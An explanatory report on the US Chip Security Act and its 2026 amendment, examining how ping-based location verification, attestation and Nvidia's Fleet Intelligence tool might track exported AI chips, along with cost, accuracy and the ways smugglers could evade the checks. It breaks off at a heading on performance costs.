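# Can tracking and tamper reporting be added to AI chips without slowing them or making them less secure?

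## What would the rules require of an AI chip?

AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs many of the leading ones. The United States restricts where companies may send the most capable chips, mainly to keep them out of China, but it has few ways to find out what happens to a chip after it is sold. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and have since rewritten, would require companies to provide a way to find out. Its supporters want the government to be able to learn where an exported chip is, whether someone other than the approved customer is using it, and whether anyone has interfered with the checks. Chip makers and some cybersecurity groups object that the necessary functions would slow the chips down and give attackers new ways in.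 How far they are right depends on what the "mechanism" required by the Act turns out to be. The drafts allow anything from an auditor's visit to a new circuit in the chip.

### The chip and the server around it

An AI chip does a narrow range of arithmetic very fast, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A typical server holds eight AI chips and one or two ordinary central processors, which run the operating system and assign work to the chips. A large data centre links thousands of these servers.

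Firmware runs beneath the customer's programs. It is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. On an AI chip, the firmware sets clock speeds, manages memory and reads the temperature sensors. The chip's designer writes it and signs it cryptographically so the hardware can reject altered versions. Because the designer can also issue updates, firmware is the natural place to add a function to a chip that has already left the factory.

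The server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. Administrators use it to switch the machine on and off, read its sensors and install updates remotely, and it keeps running when the main processors are off. Monitoring software collects the resulting telemetry, meaning operating data such as temperature, power draw and utilisation. Nvidia announced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But Fleet Intelligence is designed for customers to use, and an export rule has to work even when a customer wants to hide where its chips are.

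The device key is a secret number held inside one chip. The manufacturer fixes the key in the chip during production and keeps a record of a matching public number. The chip uses the key to sign messages. Anyone who has the public number can check these signatures but cannot forge them.

In attestation, a remote party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, joins it to the random number and signs the result with the device key. The remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's record and compares the fingerprint with those of genuine firmware versions. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

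A valid reply shows which chip's key signed it and what firmware the chip reported. Finding out where the chip is, who is using it or whether someone has opened the casing requires more than the reply itself. To check location, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive, which limits how far away the chip can be. All of this depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who copied it could produce valid replies on another machine.

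### Why diversion led to a bill

An export licence names a destination and a user. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. It is hard for the US government to detect because a company in a permitted country can buy the chips with proper papers, then ship them on or sell them to someone who does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can inspect sites and follow up tips, but the export paperwork does not record later movements.

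By December 2026 the US government was investigating alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the chip measures then before Congress gained momentum after revelations of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of a company called Megaspeed (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The Chip Security Act predates the controversy by more than a year.

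### The bill of May 2025

*Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the original House bill, H.R. 3447, from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. The bill works in two stages.

In the first stage, the Secretary of Commerce has 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The covered products are advanced chips and the computers that contain them, which the bill identifies by their export control codes. By the same deadline, the Secretary must require licence holders to report promptly to BIS any credible information that a product is not at the location named in the licence application, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with, or that someone has tried to tamper with it. Tampering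 includes efforts to disable, spoof or circumvent the location check.

The later stage begins with a study, due within a year. The Secretary would examine ways of preventing tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways of modifying how illicitly acquired chips function. That last item brings into the bill the dispute over kill switches, functions that let someone disable or slow a chip remotely. For each method, the study must cover the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, how easily it could be defeated and the estimated cost of defeating it at scale. If the Secretary judges any of the methods appropriate, the bill would make those methods compulsory within two years of the study.

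The bill defines a chip security mechanism in one line, as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". That line takes in three kinds of engineering which have little in common:

- *Software checks using existing features.* A program or firmware update makes use of what the chip already has, such as its device key and its sensors. Nothing changes in the factory, and the update can reach chips that customers already own. The price is some processor time and network traffic.
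- *New circuits on the chip.* A designer adds, for instance, a protected security processor or a dedicated activity counter. The circuit takes up silicon and power, appears only in a future generation of chips, and cannot reach any chip already in use.
- *Physical anti-tamper hardware.* Seals, meshes or sensors surround the chip, the board or the whole server. They can be tamper-evident, showing that someone opened the device, or tamper-responsive, reacting to the opening by erasing keys, for example. They need not alter the processor at all, but they add manufacturing cost and can get in the way of cooling and repair.

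An objection to one of these may not apply to another. For example, a firmware update takes up no silicon area, and the risk of remotely exploitable code is little reason to reject a seal. The bill's deadlines narrow the choice, at least for location. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and no designer could put a new circuit into production within 180 days. The location rule of May 2025 therefore in practice requires software checks, even though its definition covers much more.

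### The amendment of June 2026

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a much longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the two stages but changes what a company must show, how it may show it, and when.

Under the amendment, the check is for diversion instead of location. A chip must be "secured by" a mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names. If a customer moved licensed chips from one permitted country to another without asking, the May bill would require a licence holder who learned of the move to report it. The amendment's main requirement would be met as long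 as the chips had verifiably not gone to a destination of concern, although the move might still break other export rules.

The amendment also lists acceptable mechanisms, and only one of the named examples calls for anything to happen inside the chip:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
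- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

In computer security, "attestation" means a statement signed by the chip itself, but in the amendment it means a certification by a company. The company has to show that it keeps continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. An American cloud provider running its own data centres abroad fits that description, but a manufacturer that sells chips outright and does not handle them afterwards does not.

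The list is joined by "or", so the mechanisms are alternatives, and the Commerce Department picks among them. Rehman (2026) made this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* about an earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objected that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest operator could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. The objection seems sound as far as the wording goes, since the June text still says "periodic", but nothing in that text prevents the Secretary from requiring inspections at short notice. The Secretary may also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties according to the risk of diversion.

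The drafters also changed a qualifier between March and June. The March version, as quoted by Rehman, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it to the extent consistent with the recommendations the Secretary sends to Congress, so the Commerce Department's own report would largely determine how demanding the rule is.

| Time after enactment | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
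|---|---|---|
| At once | No step | Assessment of possible mechanisms begins |
| 180 days | Location verification compulsory; duty to report diversion and tampering | No step |
| 210 days | No step | Report to Congress on the mechanisms the Secretary plans to propose |
| 270 days | No step | Proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Study of further mechanisms due | Final rule; a chip security mechanism compulsory |
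| 2 years | Yearly reviews of new mechanisms begin | Yearly assessments of enhancements begin |
| Up to 2 years after the study or assessment | Secretary must require further mechanisms judged appropriate | Secretary may require them |

The amendment no longer guarantees tamper reports. It provides that the final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, including cases where there is evidence of tampering. The May bill requires a licence holder to report on receiving credible information that something is wrong. If the Secretary adopts the amendment's duty, a failed confirmation would be enough to require a report, even if the cause could be a network fault or a dead chip. That is presumably why the text allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. It is not clear that anyone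 would have to report an opened server if its chips still answered their pings correctly.

The later assessment covers mostly the same topics as the study of May 2025, including "the potential impact of the method on the performance" of the chips and "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities". Its list of methods to examine no longer includes workload verification or the modification of illicitly acquired chips, but a general clause still lets the Secretary examine any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

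This assessment concerns enhancements and is due two years after enactment, a year after the opening rule takes effect. The earlier assessment, which shapes the opening rule, must cover cost and technical feasibility but is not explicitly required to cover performance or new vulnerabilities. Congress would therefore not require an answer to the chip makers' two main objections until the first mechanisms were already compulsory. The May bill follows the same order on a shorter timetable.

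### What the amendment does not require

Near its end, the U.S. House of Representatives amendment sets out rules of construction, which are instructions for reading everything before them. Under these rules, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. Geofencing means making a chip work only inside a permitted area.

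These safeguards are real, but they are narrower than a ban on kill switches. They establish that Congress is not ordering the Secretary to impose one, but they do not plainly forbid the Secretary from doing so later under the discretionary power over enhancements. Any company that challenged such a rule would certainly cite them. The wording also does not define how much a function must affect a chip to hinder it. Both examples of hindering are functions that can stop a chip from working, but a lawyer could argue that a monitoring task that takes up 2% of a chip's time also hinders it. "Meaningfully" implies that some loss of security is tolerable, but the text does not specify how much or who would measure it.

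Nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to mandate a location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". This limit applies only to location verification, not to detecting tampering or unauthorised use, and the amendment's definition of a chip security mechanism still includes hardware-enabled and physical ones. A tamper sensor on the circuit board, or a new security circuit in the next generation of chips, would therefore have to pass only the tests on functionality and cybersecurity. It is fair to say the amendment rules out a hardware mandate for tracking, but not hardware mandates in general.

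The requirements also do not apply to chips inside the United States, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, or companies that only fabricate chips to other firms' designs. The Secretary may waive any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips without such mechanisms. Congress must receive a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver.

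### Duties on people and functions in chips

A rule can require people to report tampering, or it can require designers to build chips that detect it. Public debate tends to treat these as the same requirement, partly because "tamper reporting" could mean either. A company could meet a duty to report tampering without changing any chip, by passing on what a repair technician happened to notice. But little tampering will be reported if nobody is in a position to notice it.

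The drafts come closer to requiring a location function than any other. The May bill requires chips to have one, but the amendment accepts a ping as one of several options, so an exporter whose chips are in well-audited data centres might never have to turn the function on. Both versions also let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and demand the information needed to maintain it. This record would allow tracking without any technology in the chip, but its accuracy would depend on the people who fill it in.

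A chip can also serve an unauthorised user without moving. Someone in China can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. The May bill deals with this only in part, through the duty to report diversion to another user and the study of workload verification. The amendment requires the Secretary to look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the rule that follows covers only diversion. The wider defence bill of December 2026 addresses rented access. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department issue a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. This duty would also fall on people, in this case the sellers of computing time.

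In the first stage, neither version requires a chip to detect tampering. The May bill requires licence holders to report any tampering they learn of, while the amendment leaves even that to the final rule. Both defer anti-tamper methods to a later study. The drafts use "tampering" to cover both attacks on the software check, such as a falsified reply, and physical interference with the device. These require different detection technology, so a chip that catches a falsified reply may not detect that someone has opened its casing.

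### Where the legislation stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to a letter of support from the think tank American Compass. Huizenga's amendment followed in June. By mid-July the Act was reportedly in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes, to the Senate's version of the defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses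 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December 2026. Hindustan Times reported that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes language from the Chip Security Act. The chip provisions were not yet law on that date, though the House could have voted on the bill that week. Shepardson and Freifeld say only that the bill would create new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They do not say whether audits can still replace pings, or whether the June limits on kill switches, cybersecurity harm and hardware changes remain. Negotiators changed at least one companion measure, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, which McGuire said they had softened. The June amendment is therefore a good guide to what Congress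 has been considering, but the compromise may have different requirements.

The bill has supporters in both parties and, outside Congress, from American Compass and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the Senate package in Rocco's statement, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, yet Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately assured him it could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking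 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Chinese government opposes the whole package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

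## How does a chip prove where it is?

Ping-based location verification is the only mechanism named in the June amendment that involves the chip itself. A landmark server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. This method does not require the chip to determine its own position or the verifier to trust what the owner says about it.

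Since the early 2000s, engineers have located ordinary internet computers by timing their replies. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended this method for AI chips. An unsigned proposal with the same title builds on the IAPS report and on interviews with seven professors, and sets out a working procedure.

### One ping, step by step

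1. The landmark server generates a fresh random number, notes the time on its own clock and sends the number to the machine that holds the chip.
2. The machine's central processor passes the number to the AI chip. Most AI chips cannot run a network exchange themselves, so the central processor acts as a messenger.
3. The AI chip signs the number with its device key, which is a trivial amount of work beside its usual load, and the central processor sends the signed reply back.
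4. The landmark server notes the time of arrival and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record.
5. If the signature is valid, the landmark server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The random number rules out replayed replies and stops the machine from answering early. Someone who could predict the message could answer before it arrived, making the chip look closer than it was.

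The signature shows that this particular chip took part, but only if the chip signs during the timed exchange. If the landmark timed a simple echo from the central processor and collected the chip's signature afterwards, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer promptly on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. A copied device key would also let another computer answer for the chip, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by physical traits of their hardware instead.

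### From milliseconds to kilometres

The maximum distance follows from a short formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling out and back. The limit holds even if one leg is slower than the other, since neither leg can be shorter than the straight line between the two machines.

A strict proof of location has to assume that signals can travel at about 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. The essay *AI Compute Governance* instead sets the fixed limit at about 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in ordinary optical fibre, which carries nearly all long-distance internet traffic. But a microwave link carries signals through the air at almost the vacuum speed, so anyone who used one could beat a limit that assumed fibre.

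| Round trip, less processing time | Strict limit (300 km per ms) | Reach over straight fibre (200 km per ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 17.3 ms | 2,600 km | 1,730 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply in 10 ms, excluding processing time, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. The 1,500 km radius includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City, so the reply does not identify the country the chip is in, but it does rule out Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 17 ms, or 26 ms over fibre. Even Hainan, the closest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take more than 13 ms.

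The processing time in the formula is hard to set. If signing takes 5 ms and the landmark subtracts nothing for it, a reply that travelled for 10 ms counts as 15 ms, and the limit grows from 1,500 km to 2,250 km, which puts Hainan back inside the circle. Subtracting too much is worse. If the landmark allows 5 ms for signing and the chip needs only 1 ms, the owner can hide 4 ms of travel, enough to put the chip 600 km farther away than it appears. A cautious verifier therefore subtracts only the shortest time in which a genuine chip could sign, and accepts a somewhat larger circle.

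### Delay cannot make a chip look closer

An owner can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up beyond the limits of the network. If a chip in Shenzhen could answer Singapore in 26 ms but its owner delays the reply by 10 ms, the strict limit on its distance from Singapore grows from 3,900 km to 5,400 km. The larger circle still contains Shenzhen, along with many more places where the chip should not be. Routing the traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a computer's internet address, also lengthens the journey. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that deliberate delay could widen the possible area to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

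With several landmarks, each reply produces a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Delaying a reply enlarges its circle, but the chip's true position stays inside the overlap.

This guarantee weakens when the verifier wants a more precise answer. Cables do not run in straight lines and switching equipment adds time, so the strict circles are usually much larger than they need to be. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a way to shrink them by calibration. The landmarks ping each other over known distances, and the operator uses the results to draw a curve giving the greatest plausible distance for each delay. About 95% of the observed distances fall below the curve. The smaller circles are accurate only if the network behaves as ordinary networks usually do.

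IAPS warns that a well-funded smuggler could make a chip look nearer than it is by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable available for private use. Signals on this cable avoid the congestion and detours that calibration allows for, so replies arrive sooner than expected. IAPS thinks moderately and highly capable adversaries could manipulate a timing system, though it expects the system to deter most people from trying. The unsigned proposal is more optimistic and stresses that such an attack would be expensive and risk discovery.

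IAPS separates the general problem of finding any chip anywhere from the narrower "anti-smuggling" problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. The strict limit can often solve the narrower problem without calibration, as in the Singapore example. The June amendment covers only this narrower problem. A rule that required a chip's actual location, as the May bill did, would depend much more on calibration and so be easier to fool.

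### Borders, busy networks and silent chips

A chip's location is harder to prove near a border. A landmark 150 km from a restricted country must receive the chip's reply within 1 ms to prove that the chip has not crossed the border. Over fibre, only chips within 100 km of the landmark can reply that quickly, even if the cable is perfectly straight and signing takes no time. A landmark closer to the data centre shortens the journey, but each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time still adds 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark.

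According to the unsigned proposal, landmarks need to be especially dense where Taiwan is close to China and South Korea is close to North Korea. *AI Compute Governance* warns that putting a trusted server within range of every chip might be prohibitive, particularly in places prone to smuggling. Someone also has to keep those servers secure, because a corrupted landmark could report a false time.

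Network congestion can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings in a row and count only the fastest reply. Congestion can only add delay, so one fast, valid reply proves the chip is close enough even if the others are slow. Repeated pings don't help when the route itself causes the delay. In countries with less developed networks, an internet provider may send domestic traffic through a foreign exchange point and back, which makes a chip in the same city as the landmark appear far away. The proposal therefore recommends using landmarks with direct connections to chip owners' internet providers, and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of slow replies over hours or days.

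A slow reply is inconclusive because it shows only that the chip could be in a restricted country. The June amendment would allow a duty to report failed confirmations, and that duty could produce frequent false alarms if landmarks are poorly placed.

Some chips will not reply. Data centres normally block unsolicited messages from outside, so owners would have to open a route through their firewalls or let their machines contact the landmark first. A chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse has no power. An air-gapped data centre cannot answer remote pings because its operator has cut it off from the internet, perhaps for good security reasons. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests on-site audits for these facilities.

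A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. The system can then detect that the chip has stopped replying, but not where it is. Missing replies are useful evidence if someone keeps a register of which chips should reply, and from where, and if someone follows up. IAPS also suggests watching for changes in a chip's usual reply time. If it suddenly rises or falls, someone may have moved the chip, although a change in the data centre's connection could have the same effect.

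### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

Satellites can locate a phone to within a few metres, but they are harder to use for AI chips than a method with errors of tens or hundreds of kilometres. Satellite signals often fail to penetrate the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers, and AI chips have no antennas to receive them. A data centre would have to install antennas outside and run cables to the machines, and the owner would control both.

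Satellite positioning also relies on the device to calculate and report its own position. A signature proves that the report came from the chip, but the chip cannot verify that the radio signals it received were genuine. IAPS says equipment for faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200. It also doubts methods that infer location from an internet address or from nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, because these methods depend on insecure public infrastructure.

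Europe's Galileo satellite system can now authenticate its signals. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using this to supplement pings at sites near a border, if the owner agrees to install an antenna.

### How accurate have the tests been?

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that a small team of data-centre security experts demonstrated confidential, ping-based location on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip. The foundation is a think tank that supports the bill of the same name. The H100 went on sale years before anyone drafted the bill, so the demonstration is good evidence that the method can work without new circuits. It does not show how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have different networks and, in some cases, a reason to cheat.

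Published accuracy figures vary because some are medians, one is a best case and one is a range. FAI gives a median error of about 60 miles (roughly 100 km). Kohls and Diaz (2022), cited in the unsigned proposal, found a similar median error of under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from a report in Tech Times. IAPS gives a range of about 10 km to 1,000 km for the whole family of methods.

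A median error of 60 miles does not ensure near-perfect accuracy about which country a chip is in, although FAI concludes that it does. Half of all errors are larger, and even a 60-mile error could place a chip in Seoul in North Korea, though it wouldn't change the country for a chip in the middle of Australia. Accuracy may also be lower outside Europe and the United States, which have unusually dense, well-connected networks. The unsigned proposal acknowledges that accuracy in other permitted countries still needs testing.

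### What would a system cost?

IAPS estimated in 2024 that building a software-only system and running it for several years would probably cost under $1 million. The cost would be low because little new equipment is needed. The chips already hold keys, and an operator can rent landmark servers from cloud companies. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed only at countries of concern could be smaller.

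As a rough check, $1 million spread over 500 landmarks and four years comes to $500 per landmark per year. That would rent a small virtual server but leave very little for writing and testing firmware, securing the landmarks against intruders, helping customers configure their networks or investigating suspicious results. The IAPS figure is plausible for a modest technical system, but an enforcement programme would cost more.

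CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is more guarded. They judge that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections in which the owner posts a chip to the inspector, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings. They used four criteria:

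- *Verifiability*, whether an outsider can check the result.
- *Accuracy*, whether the method locates the chip closely enough.
- *Security*, whether it stands up to deliberate deception.
- *Repeatability*, whether the verifier can run the check again and again.

Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the other methods all fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

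To choose between the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence about relative cost because the result did not depend on picking a favourable scenario. It is weaker evidence about the absolute benefit because, as Feldgoise stressed to Tavenner, nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. AI Frontiers quoted a figure of about 100,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

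The CSET team still sees a need for inspectors, since a suspicious ping result is only a lead and someone has to visit the site. These visits could be the tightest constraint of all, because BIS has few staff to make them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

### The shortcomings CSET wants taken seriously

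The CSET team supports further work on pings but says the "significant shortcomings" of location verification have received too little attention. Two of them follow from how the method works. Even at its most accurate, about 20 miles, it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, as Voltgrid News notes. A buyer in Malaysia could resell chips to an unapproved firm across town, and every ping would still look right. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip, so they do not detect rented access.

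Location verification would force smugglers to spend money on evasion, and some would presumably give up, but Feldgoise calls the size of this deterrent effect unknowable. It would probably be larger among small resellers than among well-funded groups with access to private fibre or specialists who can attack the chip's key. Those well-funded groups may also move the most chips.

To address some of these weaknesses, the CSET team recommends that BIS first let each company choose its own method, provided it meets the four criteria, and decide after a trial period whether to make one compulsory. A single body would keep track of where each chip should be and verify its location, even after several changes of ownership. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for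 diversion. If the duty to verify location passed from one owner to the next, a dishonest owner could stop the checks.

The team also wants a third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer profits from its sales, and every diverted chip it reports exposes one of its own customers. A cloud company would be reporting on itself. A government agency has no sales to protect, but foreign buyers may not want American officials timing their machines directly. A third party would also have interests, at least in keeping the contract. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), for example, urges Congress to pass the bill, and GeoComply sells location technology and could expect to benefit. Certification would need to include an independent way to check the operator's results.

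### Is it "potentially infeasible"?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." These three claims deserve separate answers.

Timing replies is an established way of locating computers, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the available methods as mature. The new part is requiring it by law for AI chips whose owners may want to defeat it. The method has been tried on an AI chip, but it is untested at the scale a law would require and against owners trying to defeat it.

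"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who now works at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the necessary firmware update would not be "that much work" for Nvidia. Petrie has not built Nvidia's firmware, so this is an informed guess, but the H100 demonstration supports it. By May 2025, Nvidia had acknowledged that transmitting "limited telemetry", including information on location, was technically feasible. The private assurance that Representative Foster described to MIT Technology Review in November 2026 went further than Nvidia's public position mainly in its reported confidence. Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the assurance adds little to the engineering evidence.

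The two sides may also mean different things by "location verification". The Center for AI Safety claims that Nvidia agrees it can implement software-based location verification. An honest customer's machine can report its location with hardly any new technology, but to prove where a dishonest customer's machine is, somebody has to build and run the landmarks, time the chip's own signature and allow for unusual networks. Nvidia could truthfully say that reporting is feasible while its trade association doubts that location can be proved.

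Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but its main example supports a different objection, that a chip's location doesn't reveal how it is being used. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound objection to treating location as proof of proper use. It does not show that verifying location is impossible, or that it would be pointless when the concern is a chip that someone has physically shipped to China.

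A firmware update could locate chips that Nvidia has already exported, as FAI suggests, but only if their owners install it. Someone running smuggled chips in China has no reason to do so, and if the update comes with other software, they can block the connection. The update would help find those chips only indirectly, by confirming where the others are and leaving a list of chips that never reported a location.

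### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia already links one product, the monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence, to location. The tool was optional at first, and when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

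On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify which products they hold, and where, when BIS audits them, and that it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips covered and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

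The technical documentation describes a monitoring system in which the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent collects power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory health and errors, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent also performs attestation, in which an Nvidia service checks the GPU's signed measurements. By default this happens every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, and the customer can change the interval or switch attestation off. Attestation with this tool works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the H100 can use the tool to send health data but not to attest.

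Attestation supplies much of what a ping requires. The chip signs a statement with its own key, and Nvidia's *Usage* page shows that the agent stores an address for obtaining a "nonce", a random number used once. The documentation does not describe a landmark server or any timing of the signed reply. The *Configuration* page lists the components the agent can monitor, from clock speeds to network equipment, and none of them measures location.

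The system mostly records location as a label. Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In that version, customers created the zones and assigned machines to them by hand. Since version 1.4.2, the agent has supplied the zone, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, but whoever installs the software provides it to the agent. The field is optional, and the installer can later overwrite it.

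There is some evidence that Nvidia's tool also estimates where equipment is. The *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a data field called "location", formerly "geoLocation", without explaining how the service fills it. It could hold the customer's own entry, an estimate from the machine's internet address or something more elaborate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location by combining its readings with "communications latency", but gives no source for this. The release notes do mention measuring latency, in version 1.5, but for troubleshooting the flow of data from the agents to Nvidia, which is very different from timing a chip's signature at a trusted server.

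According to Nvidia's published account, Fleet Intelligence can establish which newer chips are responding and whether their firmware is genuine, but its evidence of where they are is weaker than a timed reply. Customers can also request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature would show a BIS auditor that nobody had altered the report after Nvidia's service produced it, but not that the zone labels in it were correct.

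Nvidia could close much of this gap in software by adding landmark servers and timing the signed exchange it already uses. Until it does, the tool will be more useful for auditing honest customers than for catching dishonest ones. The tool might still count under the June amendment's clause on other mechanisms, but unless an inspector checked it, a location the customer typed in would hardly give the "significant confidence" that the clause requires.

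## How much computing performance would monitoring cost?

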